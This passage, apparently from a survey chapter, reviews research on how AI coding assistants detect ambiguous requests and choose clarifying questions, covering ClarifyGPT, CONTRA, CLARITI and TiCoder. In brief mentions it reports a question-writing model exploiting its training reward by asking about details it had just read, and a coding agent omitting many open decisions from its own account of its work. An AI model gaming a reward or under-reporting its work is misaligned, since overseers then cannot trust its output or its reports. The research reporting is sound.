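4. The system runs every program on every input. If the outputs all match, it treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs.
5. If the outputs differ, it groups the programs that behave alike and takes one from each group. The model compares these programs, works out what in the request could explain the difference, and writes questions about it.
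6. The system adds the questions and the user's answers to the request and generates the final program.

Some programs sampled for the prompt "Write a function to sort a list of elements" may sort in ascending order and others in descending order. Running them on [3, 1, 2] separates them into groups by output, and the model can then ask which order the user wants.

Mu and colleagues tried this on 427 MBPP problems with GPT-4. The method flagged 140 of them as ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people answered the questions, and the share of problems that GPT-4 solved rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. However, those people could see example tests with the correct outputs, so they knew exactly what the program should do.

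The method relies on clear requests leading to programs that behave alike and unclear requests leading to programs that don't. But programs written from a clear request will also behave differently if some of them contain mistakes, and the user then gets a needless question. If all the samples reflect the same assumption about an unclear request, the system returns one of them without asking anything, and this failure is harder to detect.

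### When every sample makes the same assumption

In a collapse, all samples behave the same even though the request allows several readings. To measure how often this happens, Richter and Papadakis tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on three benchmarks: MBPP, HumanEval (164 hand-written Python problems) and LiveCodeBench (182 recent competition-style programming problems). They used each benchmark's original descriptions and underspecified versions from two earlier studies that Papadakis co-wrote. MBPP had three such versions, with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions.

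For each task, they generated programs one at a time and ran them on a set of inputs, stopping as soon as one behaved differently from the first. If ten programs in a row behaved the same, they counted the task as collapsed. They counted the collapse as harmful if all the programs also failed the benchmark's original tests, which represented what the user intended.

Between 50% and 73% of the underspecified MBPP tasks collapsed, depending on the model and the type of description. Harmful collapse affected 23% to 55% of them. Results on the other two benchmarks were less uniform.

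| Benchmark | Harmful collapse with the original descriptions | Effect of underspecified descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 10% to 16% | Multiplied by 1.45 to 5.53 |
| HumanEval | From 3% | Multiplied by 1.07 to 3.67 |
| LiveCodeBench | 18% to 32% | Multiplied by 0.92 to 1.00 |

MBPP task 294 is an example of a harmful collapse. The task is to write a function that finds the maximum value in a list containing different types of data. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs returned the largest number every time, counting both whole numbers and decimals, but the benchmark's tests required the largest whole number. Most people would probably have made the model's choice, and the system could not have detected the error from ten identical programs. The pump engineers who all assumed the minimum water level were in the same position.

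Underspecified descriptions made almost no difference on LiveCodeBench, probably for two reasons. First, the problems include example inputs and correct outputs, which make up for some of the missing words, as they also do in HumanEval. Second, the problems are hard. Since 18% to 32% of them collapsed harmfully even with the original descriptions, it seems that ten samples can often share an error caused by limited capability as well as one caused by misreading. Harmful collapse therefore doesn't measure only misunderstood intent. The increase on MBPP is better evidence of misunderstanding, because only the descriptions of the tasks changed.

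The top of the MBPP range also needs careful interpretation. For GPT-4.1-mini, harmful collapse was 23.0% with ambiguous descriptions, 32.3% with incomplete ones and 49.7% with contradictory ones. Contradictory descriptions are a harsh test of whether a model can find the intended result, because they may point away from it. Even so, at the 23.0% rate for ambiguous descriptions, a system like ClarifyGPT would return a wrong program without asking a question on nearly a quarter of those tasks.

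ClarifyGPT would also lack the inputs that Richter and Papadakis mainly used to compare programs, because they came from the benchmarks' own tests, which a system in use doesn't have. When they replaced those inputs with 1,000 generated ones per task for Claude Sonnet 4.5, harmful collapse rose slightly on most of the underspecified sets, by up to 14%, but fell by almost half on LiveCodeBench.

More samples and more randomness both reduce harmful collapse. On the original MBPP descriptions, the rate for GPT-4.1-mini fell from 19.6% with five samples to 11.1% with ten and 8.5% with 25. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, which makes the model's output more random, lowered the rate from 15.1% to 10.3% without requiring more samples.

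The number of samples needed to rule out a second behaviour follows from the same reasoning as coverage. If each sample has a probability ε of behaving differently from those already seen, k samples all miss that behaviour with probability (1 − ε)^k. To keep this below δ requires

k = log(δ) / log(1 − ε),

rounded up. Finding any behaviour with a share of at least 1%, with 95% confidence, takes 299 samples. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost over $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten samples per task and $1.30 for one.

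A dollar per task may be a fair price where a misreading would ruin a morning's work, but it gives less protection than the formula implies. The 1% is how often the model produces a behaviour, and a user may want something the model never produces. In the sales example, there is about a 60% chance that all ten samples would use the calendar quarter. The assistant would conclude that the request was clear, although the calendar quarter is wrong for four managers in ten. With 300 samples it would almost certainly notice the fiscal quarter, but it would still never find the reading in which the user wants the last three full months.

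Disagreement among samples is still a useful warning that a request is unclear. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs disagreed 2.8 times as much on average when descriptions were underspecified. But the experiments show that samples can agree even when a request is unclear. A question prompted by disagreement can also miss the important gap, because the question is about whatever the samples happened to differ on. In some of the simulated conversations, that was only an unusual input.

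### Disagreement in code and in logic

Other experiments found more disagreement, though not always because of ambiguity. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Orchid, a benchmark built from 1,304 programming tasks. They rewrote each task description in four ways, adding lexical ambiguity, syntactic ambiguity, semantic ambiguity or vagueness. One task asks for the strings in a list that "contain given pattern". Given the pattern "a*" and a list of "aaa", "aa", "a" and "b", a program that looks for those exact characters returns nothing, while one that reads the pattern as "any number of a's" and requires the whole string to match returns the first three.

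Each model wrote five programs per description, and Yang and colleagues counted how many pairs of programs differed on at least one test. On the tasks taken from HumanEval, 28% of GPT-4's pairs differed when the description was ambiguous and 14% when it was clear. Ambiguity doubled the rate, as ClarifyGPT's assumption would predict, but more than 70% of the pairs from deliberately ambiguous descriptions still passed and failed the same tests. ClarifyGPT would also ask unnecessary questions about some clear descriptions. It asks whenever one program differs from the rest, so it would probably flag a larger share of clear descriptions than the 14% of pairs that differed.

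Comparing different models produces more disagreement, but most of it has causes other than ambiguity. On a second set of tasks, 57% of pairs drawn from several models differed when the description was ambiguous, and 51% differed when it was clear. The models vary in ability, so one may fail a test that another passes. All of Orchid's models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

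Disagreement may also depend on the form in which a model writes its samples. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, studied 64 safety requirements for a haemodialysis machine. Their system, VeriMed, has a language model translate each requirement into a logical formula five times. A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, then checks whether any state of the machine would satisfy one formula and break another. If it finds such a state, it returns it as a separating input.

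VeriMed flagged 12 of the 64 requirements, or 19%. One requires the temperature of the cleaning fluid to be "within 33 to 40°C", and the formulas differed on whether exactly 33 and 40 were allowed. Two others set different limits for detecting air in the blood, one for flows of 0 to 200 millilitres per minute and the other for 200 to 400, so a flow of exactly 200 falls under both.

Logic probably exposes such gaps because a formula must explicitly include or exclude the end of a range, and because the solver considers every possible state, whereas a comparison of programs covers only the inputs somebody tried. Mitsui takes the result as a sign that collapse may be partly specific to code. The experiments can't settle this, because nobody translated the same requirements into both programs and formulas. We also don't know how many of the 52 requirements that VeriMed passed were ambiguous in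 a way that none of the five translations revealed.

Once VeriMed has found a disagreement, a language model rewrites the requirement until five new translations agree. This worked for all 12, but agreement among translations is not evidence of what the requirement's writer meant. One requirement had the machine deliver a drug that prevents clotting "at the set rate or set volume". The rewritten version has it deliver the drug at exactly the set rate and omits the set volume option. At the end, VeriMed shows the new wording to a person, who would have to notice the omission.

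### Reading the request as well as the samples

A model can also look for gaps in a request without generating any answers. In *Two Surfaces of Ambiguity*, Liu and Erdelt (2026) call this introspection and compare it with sampling on 300 database requests, in which researchers had marked 1,550 gaps. For introspection, one call to a model listed every ambiguity it could find in each request. For sampling, one call wrote ten different database queries for each request, and a second call turned the differences between them into questions. A combined method pooled the questions from both.

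The table gives the share of gaps that each method found, as a range across three openly available models.

| Type of gap | Introspection | Sampling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user wants done, such as what "top" ranks by | 86–95% | 74–89% | 92–97% |
| Whether to keep records with no match in another table | 20–38% | 40–86% | 48–89% |
| How to treat missing values | 17–23% | 28–38% | 38–41% |
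| All marked gaps | 57–63% | 53–66% | 66–72% |

For a request about a museum's collection, introspection led to a question about which measure of priority to use for each dynasty, while sampling led to one about what to do with records that had no match in a related table. The first gap is visible in the wording, but hardly anyone would think of the second before writing the query, which has to handle those records one way or the other. Similarly, introspection should lead to a question about "last quarter" in the sales manager's request, while sampling might show that some invoices have no date.

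The prompt in this experiment asked for ten different interpretations, so the samples were not independent repetitions. A version with ten separate calls found about as many gaps. The model also didn't always ask a question when the samples disagreed. On tasks where the request left rounding unspecified, the sampled queries visibly differed in 44% of cases, but for 87% of the rounding gaps that the method missed, the model had asked nothing about rounding.

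Introspection has the opposite weakness. It finds gaps almost everywhere. Yang and colleagues asked models whether descriptions were ambiguous, in a test where half of them were, and only about half of the descriptions the models flagged were ambiguous. Claude 3.5 caught nearly all the ambiguous descriptions by flagging nearly everything. In a smaller trial by Mitsui, models that reviewed only the request named the open choice in all 30 reviews, but they typically listed seven points per review, and only 17% of all the points concerned that choice. When they also reviewed the finished program and its tests, they named the choice in only 4 of 30 reviews.

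Liu and Erdelt also gave the questions to an agent that could ask them of a simulated user before writing its final query. Questions from introspection alone raised the agent's score, out of 100, from 13.0 to 20.4 with one model, 17.9 to 24.6 with another, and 24.3 to 26.4 with the third. Adding the questions from sampling changed these scores by less than one point. The benchmark classes most of the extra gaps that sampling found as non-critical, and its scoring often ignores their effects, so the result may understate their importance in a real database. The agent also had little room to use the extra questions, because the combined method produced 12 to 17 per request, or about ten after merging duplicates, and the simulated user would answer only three.

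## How to find a question worth asking

A careful review of a request can produce far more questions than anyone will answer, so the assistant has to choose among them.

A question is worth asking if its answer would change the result, the assistant doesn't already have that answer, and the user can give it. For the sales manager, "Calendar quarter or fiscal quarter?" meets all three conditions. "Is this for a meeting?" fails the first if the totals are the same either way. "Which year?" fails the second, because the manager asked about "last quarter" on 10 June, which settles the year. "Which database column records refunds?" could change the totals, but a sales manager probably can't answer it.

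### Expected information gain

A common way to rank questions is by expected information gain, which is how much the answer reduces uncertainty about intent on average. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces the measure to Lindley, who proposed it in 1956.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the readings have probabilities p, their entropy in bits is

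H = −sum of p × log2(p).

Entropy is 0 when one reading is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. The three readings of "last quarter", at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, have an entropy of 1.30 bits. The expected information gain of a question q is the entropy before asking, minus the average entropy that remains afterwards:

EIG(q) = H(intent) − sum over answers a of P(a) × H(intent given a).

Suppose the assistant asks, "Do you mean the fiscal quarter?" The manager says yes with probability 0.3, which leaves no uncertainty. The manager says no with probability 0.7, which leaves the calendar quarter at 6/7 and the last three full months at 1/7, an entropy of 0.59 bits. The gain is 1.30 − 0.7 × 0.59, or 0.88 bits.

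| Question | Expected information gain |
|---|---|
| "Do you mean the last three full months?" | 0.47 bits |
| "Do you mean the fiscal quarter?" | 0.88 bits |
| "Do you mean the calendar quarter?" | 0.97 bits |
| "Which of the three do you mean?" | 1.30 bits |

A yes-or-no question provides the most information when yes and no are equally likely, and on average it provides at most one bit. A question with more possible answers can provide more.

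These figures assume that the manager's intent fixes the answer. A manager might say yes to "Do you want the standard figures?" whichever months they meant, and that answer would reveal nothing. A second way of writing the formula makes the problem visible:

EIG(q) = H(answer) − average over intents of H(answer given intent).

The first term is how hard the answer is to predict, and the second is how hard it would still be to predict for someone who knew the intent. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with 20 Questions, where a player tries to identify a famous person. In its made-up figures, the answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and the answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has 0.89. Knowing who the person is nearly settles the first question but leaves 0.88 bits of doubt about the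 second, so the first question gains 0.80 bits and the second gains 0.01.

Leaving out the second term makes the questions less effective. In the game with 100 celebrities, GPT-4o identified 86% of them when it chose questions with the full formula, 64% when it used only the first term, and 45% when it asked whatever seemed informative.

### Splitting a sample of solutions

An assistant rarely has a list of possible readings with a probability for each. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) build a substitute by sampling solutions. Their example is the request "Write a function to search for an item in a list", for which a model might write four programs. The first returns true or false. The second and third return the item's position, but if the item is missing, the second returns nothing and the third stops with an error. The fourth returns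 every position where the item occurs.

The system next writes several candidate questions and works out which answer each sampled program implies. Asking "Should it return whether the item is there, or where it is?" separates the first program from the other three, a gain of 0.81 bits. Asking what the function should return when it searches [1, 2] for 5 separates all four, a gain of 2 bits. The system asks the question with the highest gain, adds the answer to the request, samples new solutions that fit it, and repeats.

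The method treats every sampled solution as equally likely, however often the model tends to produce it, because a model's probabilities reflect its training and may not suit this user. The best question with a given number of answers is then the one that divides the solutions into equal groups.

Kobalczyk and colleagues tested the assumption that sampled answers are equally likely, using a ten-question version of 20 Questions with 15 animals. They scored each method by how high the right animal appeared in the model's final list of guesses, with 10 for first place and 0 if it was absent. GPT-3.5 scored 6.2 when it treated the sampled animals as equally likely and 4.1 when it weighted them by its own probabilities. GPT-4o-mini scored 6.8 and 6.0. Sampling had less of an advantage over simpler methods with GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model, which scored 6.6 when it wrote five questions and picked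 the best by judgement alone.

In a second experiment, the questions were program tests. For some, the user accepted or rejected a proposed output, and for others, the user gave the correct output for a given input. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini's programs were correct on 48 problems from HumanEval and 47 from APPS, a harder set of competition problems.

| Problems | Type of question | No questions | Four questions without selection | Four questions chosen by information gain |
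|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Accept or reject an output | About 70% | 79.6% | 81.5% |
| HumanEval | Give the output | About 71% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| APPS | Accept or reject an output | About 36% | 62.9% | 75.3% |
| APPS | Give the output | About 35% | 75.1% | 87.2% |

Choosing the questions well made a large difference on APPS and very little on HumanEval. Asking for an output worked better than asking for a yes or no, but a person would have to work out the output. In the experiment, the benchmark's correct program supplied every answer.

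The rise from 35% to 87% also overstates how much intent the questions recovered. Each answer became a test that later programs had to pass, so it removed programs with ordinary mistakes as well as programs based on the wrong reading. On hard problems like those in APPS, removing mistakes probably accounts for much of the gain. A test can split the samples evenly because half of them contain the same bug, in which case the user is helping to debug the program. The method also has no way to detect whether a request is ambiguous or determine when to stop asking.

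### Informative but useless

A question can have high information gain without helping with the task. Suppose the sales manager is equally likely to want the totals for a meeting or for something else, regardless of which months they meant. Asking whether the totals are for a meeting would resolve that uncertainty, but the assistant would send the same spreadsheet either way.

| Question | Expected information gain | Chance of sending the right months afterwards |
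|---|---|---|
| "Is this for a meeting?" | 1.00 bit | 0.60 |
| "Do you mean the fiscal quarter?" | 0.88 bits | 0.90 |

The first question has the higher information gain because its two answers are equally likely. But after learning about the meeting, the assistant still has to guess which months the manager wants, and the calendar quarter is still right with probability 0.60. The second question raises that probability to 0.90. The assistant sends the fiscal figures after a yes and the calendar figures after a no, so it is wrong only if the manager wanted the last three full months.

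*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to information gain. It instead ranks questions by value of information, which is how much knowing the answer improves the expected result.

Active Task Disambiguation mostly avoids this problem by measuring uncertainty over solutions. If both answers to the meeting question led to the same spreadsheet, the question would not split a sample of spreadsheets. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) takes a similar approach to open-ended requests such as "Give me some gift ideas". To build training data, it has several models respond to a request, groups the responses by meaning, and selects the question whose simulated answer most reduces the disagreement among them.

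Both methods still count every difference between solutions equally. If half the sampled spreadsheets list regions down the side and half list them across the top, a question about layout gains one bit of information. That is more than the question about the fiscal quarter gains, even though most managers would care more about getting the right months than the right layout.

### Writing the program both ways

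*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tests directly whether the answer to a question would change a program. Its method first collects as many candidate questions as it can, then discards most of them.

In each round, the system prompts a model for questions twice, once with the request and the questions found so far, to find others, and once with only the request, so that the earlier list doesn't steer it. The system merges duplicates and stops when two rounds in a row add nothing new, or when it reaches a limit. It then writes two plausible answers to each question, and these should differ only on the point the question raises. For Mitsui's function that computes the volume of a sphere, one candidate question would be "What should happen if the radius is negative?", with the answers "report an error" and "apply the formula anyway".

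Each question then has to pass three checks. A question passes the relevance check if it concerns something the program must do and its two answers would have the program do different things. It fails the resolution check if the request already contains the answer. To reject a question on this ground, the model must cite words in the request that support one answer and rule out the other.

For the last check, the model writes three programs for each of the two answers, plus at least seven inputs that are valid under both. The system runs all six programs on every input. A group's result is the output that at least two of its three programs give. The question passes if the two groups have different results on at least one input. For the sphere programs, a radius of −2 would be such an input.

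Requiring two out of three programs to agree makes a bug in a single program less likely to trigger a question, a protection ClarifyGPT lacks.

CONTRA can also avoid collapse. A program written under the instruction "use the fiscal quarter" will give a different total even if the model would always have chosen the calendar quarter without it. The model still has to generate the question, though. Fang and colleagues also point out that when the six programs agree, the inputs may not have revealed the difference between them.

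A selector picks one of the surviving questions to ask. After each answer, it reviews the rest, because one answer may settle another question or make it pointless. For example, if the user says that a program will only receive positive numbers, questions about negative numbers are no longer needed. The process ends when the selector stops it, when no questions remain, or after five questions.

### Most of the needed questions go unasked

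The same research group had built a benchmark for this problem, *ClarifyCodeBench*, a few months earlier (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026). They took programming problems from LiveCodeBench and had two doctoral students delete one to three pieces of necessary information from each, without adding or rewriting anything. This produced 419 underspecified tasks with 690 gaps. For every gap, the students wrote the question a model should ask and took its answer from the deleted text. Another 80 tasks are fully specified, so any question about them is unnecessary.

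GPT-4o simulates the user by comparing each question with the students' list three times and taking the majority verdict. If the question matches an item on the list, the model receives the deleted information. Otherwise, it is told only that the point is not ambiguous. These verdicts agreed closely with human judgements on a sample of questions.

Models did poorly when asking was optional. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29 questions per task, when the tasks needed about 1.65. On tasks with two gaps, even the best model asked both of the right questions only 8% of the time. Letting models reason at length before responding hardly changed how well they asked. They were fairly good at noticing a missing unit or number of decimal places, though there were few such gaps. They nearly always failed to notice when a rule for comparing things was missing, such as how to break a tie.

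The *CONTRA* experiments used newer models and allowed up to five questions per task. Precision is the share of a method's questions that matched a gap it had not already covered. Recall is the share of all the gaps that it asked about. F1 combines the two in a single score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table gives averages over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With direct prompting, the model decides whether to ask a question or write code. Ask-or-Assume adds a second agent that reviews this decision.

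| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |
| Ask-or-Assume | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Direct prompting | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |

The best method asked only 38% of the needed questions, and more than half of its questions matched nothing on the list.

A system can usually improve precision at the expense of recall, or the reverse. A model that asks only when a gap is obvious will have high precision and low recall. With direct prompting, 59% of GPT-5.5's questions were on target, but it asked only 15% of the ones it needed. ClarifyGPT asks too many questions. With GPT-5-mini, it asked roughly 275 for every 100 gaps and found 37 of the gaps. CONTRA found 35 with about 95 questions, roughly a third as many.

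CONTRA shows the same trade-off. When the researchers removed the check that runs code, GPT-5-mini's recall rose from 34.6% to 38.9%, but its precision fell from 36.2% to 28.0%. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which suits a benchmark better than it suits any particular job. Someone starting a week-long agent run might accept three pointless questions to catch one serious gap, but someone who wants a ten-line script would not.

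A model may fail to ask a clarifying question because it doesn't know the other possible reading. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has learned about only one of the films can't ask which one the user means.

On ClarifyCodeBench, the models seem to have had more trouble recognizing the right questions than generating them. Within about four rounds of collection, CONTRA had generated most of the questions on the students' list. The checks then discarded some of them, leaving about 50%, and the selector asked 38%.

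The missed questions also reduced correctness less than the recall figures suggest. CONTRA raised GPT-5.5's recall from 15% to 37%, but the share of correct programs rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 56.1% to 57.3%. The models probably guessed many of the missing details correctly, or remembered the original problems, which are public.

Some of the gaps may not be real, either. One task asks for the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string, and the students deleted a sample in which ABC becomes ABCBA. A model then returned the longer ABCCBA. But the request still contained the word "shortest", so this looks more like a capability error than a gap the model should have asked about.

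Other gaps become visible only after the code exists. The researchers built a plugin for Claude Code that reviews finished work and lists the choices the request left open. In their demonstration, a developer asks to add support for Brotli, a compression format. The feature needs version 1.25 of another library, but the project accepts versions as old as 1.21.1, and the request doesn't specify whether to raise that minimum. On 40 small tasks from six Python projects, the plugin listed 262 such decisions, and the agent had left 116 of them out of its own account of its work. Nobody measured how many of the 116 a developer would have wanted to know about.

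### What the user is able to answer

ClarifyCodeBench's simulated user has an answer to every question on the list, but real users may not have one even when the question is good. In 2008, Bettenburg and colleagues surveyed developers and users of Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla, three large software projects. According to Aranda (2011), in *What Makes a Good Bug Report?*, the 466 responses showed a mismatch between what developers need and what users supply. *Enhancing Mobile App Bug Reporting via Real-time Understanding of Reproduction Steps* (2022) reports that developers most wanted the steps that reproduce a fault, the stack trace (the program's record of where it was when it failed) and test cases, and that these were also the hardest things for reporters to provide.

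*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) examines which missing information matters and which questions users can answer. It sorts missing information into six categories, based on experts' notes on 112 badly underspecified software issues: the error, the expected behaviour, implementation details, steps to reproduce the fault, software versions, and outside references such as documentation.

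GPT-5 then rewrote 500 complete issues with some of these categories removed, and a coding agent that could not ask questions attempted 700 of the rewritten versions. Its success rate was 23.7%, compared with 43.8% on the full issues.

To estimate how much each category contributed, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict success from the categories present in an issue. They then calculated a Shapley value for each category, which is the average change in the prediction when that category is added, taken over different orders of adding the categories. Error information had the largest value, 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098. Expected behaviour had a value of 0.057 and outside references 0.036.

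The ranking is tentative because the confidence intervals overlap. The paper also argues that the information people most often leave out is not the information that matters most. However, its table and text give different categories as the most often missing, and if the table is right, error information is both left out most often and ranked most important.

The low value for expected behaviour matters to anyone interested in intent because expected behaviour is the category closest to what the user wants. An error message mainly helps an agent find where to look, as the file locations did in the group's earlier experiment.

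To study which questions users can answer, the researchers had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about the 500 shortened issues. A question counted as redundant if the shortened issue contained the answer, answerable if only the full issue did, and unanswerable if neither did. The researchers found 60 characteristics that differed between answerable and unanswerable questions and grouped them into four pieces of advice.

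| Advice | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for evidence the user can share | "Share the stack trace" | "What is the middleware execution order?" |
| Ask for a precise value | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" |
| Ask for as little as possible | "Provide a 10-line script demonstrating this" | "Describe your entire architecture" |
| Ask for something the user can do or see | "Run pytest -v and share output" | "What would happen if you refactored?" |

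The full issue is only a stand-in for what its writer knew. A person can run a command and report output that wasn't in the issue, so some "unanswerable" questions would get answers in real life. Other people will have forgotten details they once wrote down.

### Rewarding relevance and answerability

Vijayvargiya and colleagues used these findings to train CLARITI, a small model that writes questions for a separate coding agent. They started with Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it on 3,000 examples of underspecified issues paired with suitable questions. The model learned to ask questions, but it often asked generic ones or asked about things the issue already mentioned. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes sets of questions and training makes the higher-scoring sets more likely.

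The obvious score would be whether the coding agent went on to fix the fault. This would require a full run of the agent, with up to 30 steps, for every set of questions, and a failed run wouldn't show which question was at fault. A second language model therefore scored each set on four properties:

1. Non-redundancy is the share of questions whose answers are not already in the issue.
2. Diversity is the share of questions that are not similar to each other or to questions about other issues.
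3. Answerability is the share of questions that the full issue answers.
4. Relevance is the average weight of the categories that the questions ask about, based on the Shapley values. Error information has a weight of 0.340, expected behaviour 0.105 and outside references 0.065.

The reward is the average of the four scores, but a set that fails one stage gets no reward and doesn't reach the next. The order matters because a model could otherwise score highly on answerability by asking about things it had just read. Without the first stage, CLARITI learned to ask which exit code a build returned after reading a report that the build "fails with exit code 1".

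The researchers compared question writers on 250 underspecified issues, using the same coding agent throughout. A simulated user answered the questions using the full issue.

| Question writer | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, with the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three issues, so the two are best regarded as equal, but CLARITI needed 41% fewer questions. It devoted 26% of its questions to error information, compared with 10% for GPT-5. In one issue, a documentation tool was adding unwanted spaces to PDF files. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduced the problem, and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces in an intermediate file were explicit characters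 or "TeX glue", a typesetting detail that few people reporting the fault would understand.

Removing the relevance score from training lowered the success rate to 32.0%, and removing the answerability score lowered it to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context, but the evidence for this is thin. Without the answerability score, 34% of the model's questions were answerable. GPT-5 nano had about the same share, yet its questions led to a success rate of 29.6%, so something else must have contributed to the drop.

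By this measure, 37% of the finished model's questions were answerable, almost the same share as for GPT-5. At three questions per issue, it got roughly one answer per issue, compared with about two for GPT-5. CLARITI did as well with fewer answers, probably because more of its questions were about the error. A person would still have had to read about two unanswerable questions for every answerable one.

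## Letting the user choose between worked results

Someone who can't answer a question about how a program works may still see at once that its output is wrong. A system can therefore sample several results first and let the user choose between them, so that they don't have to put what they meant into words.

A user may recognise a satisfactory result without being able to say what makes it satisfactory, write Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) in *How Systems Treat Intent*. They quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote, "We can know more than we can tell." Software developers know the problem as "I'll know it when I see it", which Boehm (2000) shortens to IKIWISI in *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change* and lists among the developments that had made requirements harder to handle. The sales manager, for example, may never have thought of a quarter as "fiscal"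 or "calendar", but would recognise the total that the finance team announced in May.

Showing results can also go wrong if the user has too much to read, if none of the results fit, or if the user settles for one because it is available.

### Prototypes and written specifications

Long before language models existed, software engineers compared describing a program with showing one. In *Prototyping Versus Specifying*, Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt (1984) had seven student teams build the same interactive tool for estimating the cost of a software project. Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995) give the details in *Prototyping and Specifying*. The teams had ten weeks. Four wrote a requirements document and a design document before the final program. The other three wrote neither, but had to have a working prototype halfway through. The course leaders gave feedback on the documents and prototypes.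 At the end, the researchers rated each product from 0 to 10 on four qualities.

| Average per team | Specifying | Prototyping |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 584 | 325 |
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 |
| Ease of learning | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Ease of use | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Robustness | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Functionality | 6.1 | 4.8 |

The prototyping teams did about 45% less work and wrote about 40% less code than the specifying teams, and their total scores were almost identical. Their products were easier to use and learn, while the specifying teams' products did more, were less likely to crash or lose data, and had parts that were easier to fit together.

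Kwan and Berry's *Specify First or Build First?* summarises comments from the students that help explain the difference in functionality. A specifying team would respond to a new feature with "Sure, that's just another sentence in the spec", while a prototyping team would add it only if there was time. The difference in robustness may have a simpler cause. People trying out a prototype notice an awkward menu immediately, but they may never enter the data that makes it crash.

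The time savings are less certain than they look because the prototyping teams had fewer documents to write, were slightly smaller on average, and had more programming experience (an average of 53 months, compared with 36). Kwan and Berry point out that the task was mostly to design a user interface, which suits prototyping because people can see and react to an interface. Since the researchers who set the task also rated the products, the experiment can't show whether prototypes help customers with unstated needs.

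In 1990, two teams at Aalborg University built the same product using both specifications and prototypes. Mathiassen and colleagues report that these teams scored higher than either of the earlier groups on all four qualities. But the students also had better computers, fewer other courses and a say in designing the experiment, and they worked longer (743 hours per team). Two of the three raters were their supervisors.

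### TiCoder

TiCoder, the coding tool that Lahiri describes, shows the user small cases on which candidate programs disagree, whereas a prototype gives the user one large result to examine. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced the tool. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues tested it with people and on benchmarks in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024).

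1. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, each pairing an input with an expected output.
2. The system runs every test on every program.
3. It ranks the tests by how evenly they split the programs into those that pass and those that fail.
4. It shows the top test to the user, who accepts it, rejects it or marks it as undefined, meaning that the program should never receive such an input. In a second version of the tool, a user who rejects a test can also supply the correct output.
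5. It removes the programs that contradict the user's answer and returns to step 3, until it runs out of tests or reaches a set number of questions.
6. It returns the accepted tests and the remaining programs, starting with those that passed the most generated tests.

The ranking in step 3 uses a simple score:

score = size of the smaller group / size of the larger group.

A test scores 1 if half the programs pass it and 0 if they all do. When half pass, the system can discard half the programs whether the user accepts or rejects the test.

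One MBPP task asks for a function that returns true if a text contains "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". Suppose the model writes three programs. The first accepts exactly two sequences, such as "aa_bb". The second also accepts longer chains, such as "aa_bb_cc", and the third accepts both these chains and capital letters. A test that expects true for "aa_bb" scores 0, because all three programs pass it. A test that expects true for "aa_bb_cc" scores 1/2, because two programs pass it and one fails. A user who wanted exactly two sequences rejects the second test, which leaves only the first program. Few people would think to mention chains of three in their request.

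The score ignores programs that crash, so TiCoder can waste a question. In one case the top-ranked test gave a function an empty list. Of 80 candidate programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, so the score was 8/11. But the function was never meant to receive an empty list, so the correct answer was "undefined" and TiCoder couldn't remove any programs.

### What happened when people used it

Fakhoury and colleagues recruited 15 Python programmers, nine of them academics. Each participant did three tasks, using a different assistant for each. Every task came with five programs, one correct and four with bugs, and the participant had to find the correct one. The first assistant showed all five. The second first asked the participant to accept or reject two tests, and the third first asked for the correct outputs for the inputs in those tests. The second and third assistants then removed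 the programs that contradicted the participant's answers.

| | No tests | Accept or reject | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Reported mental load (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

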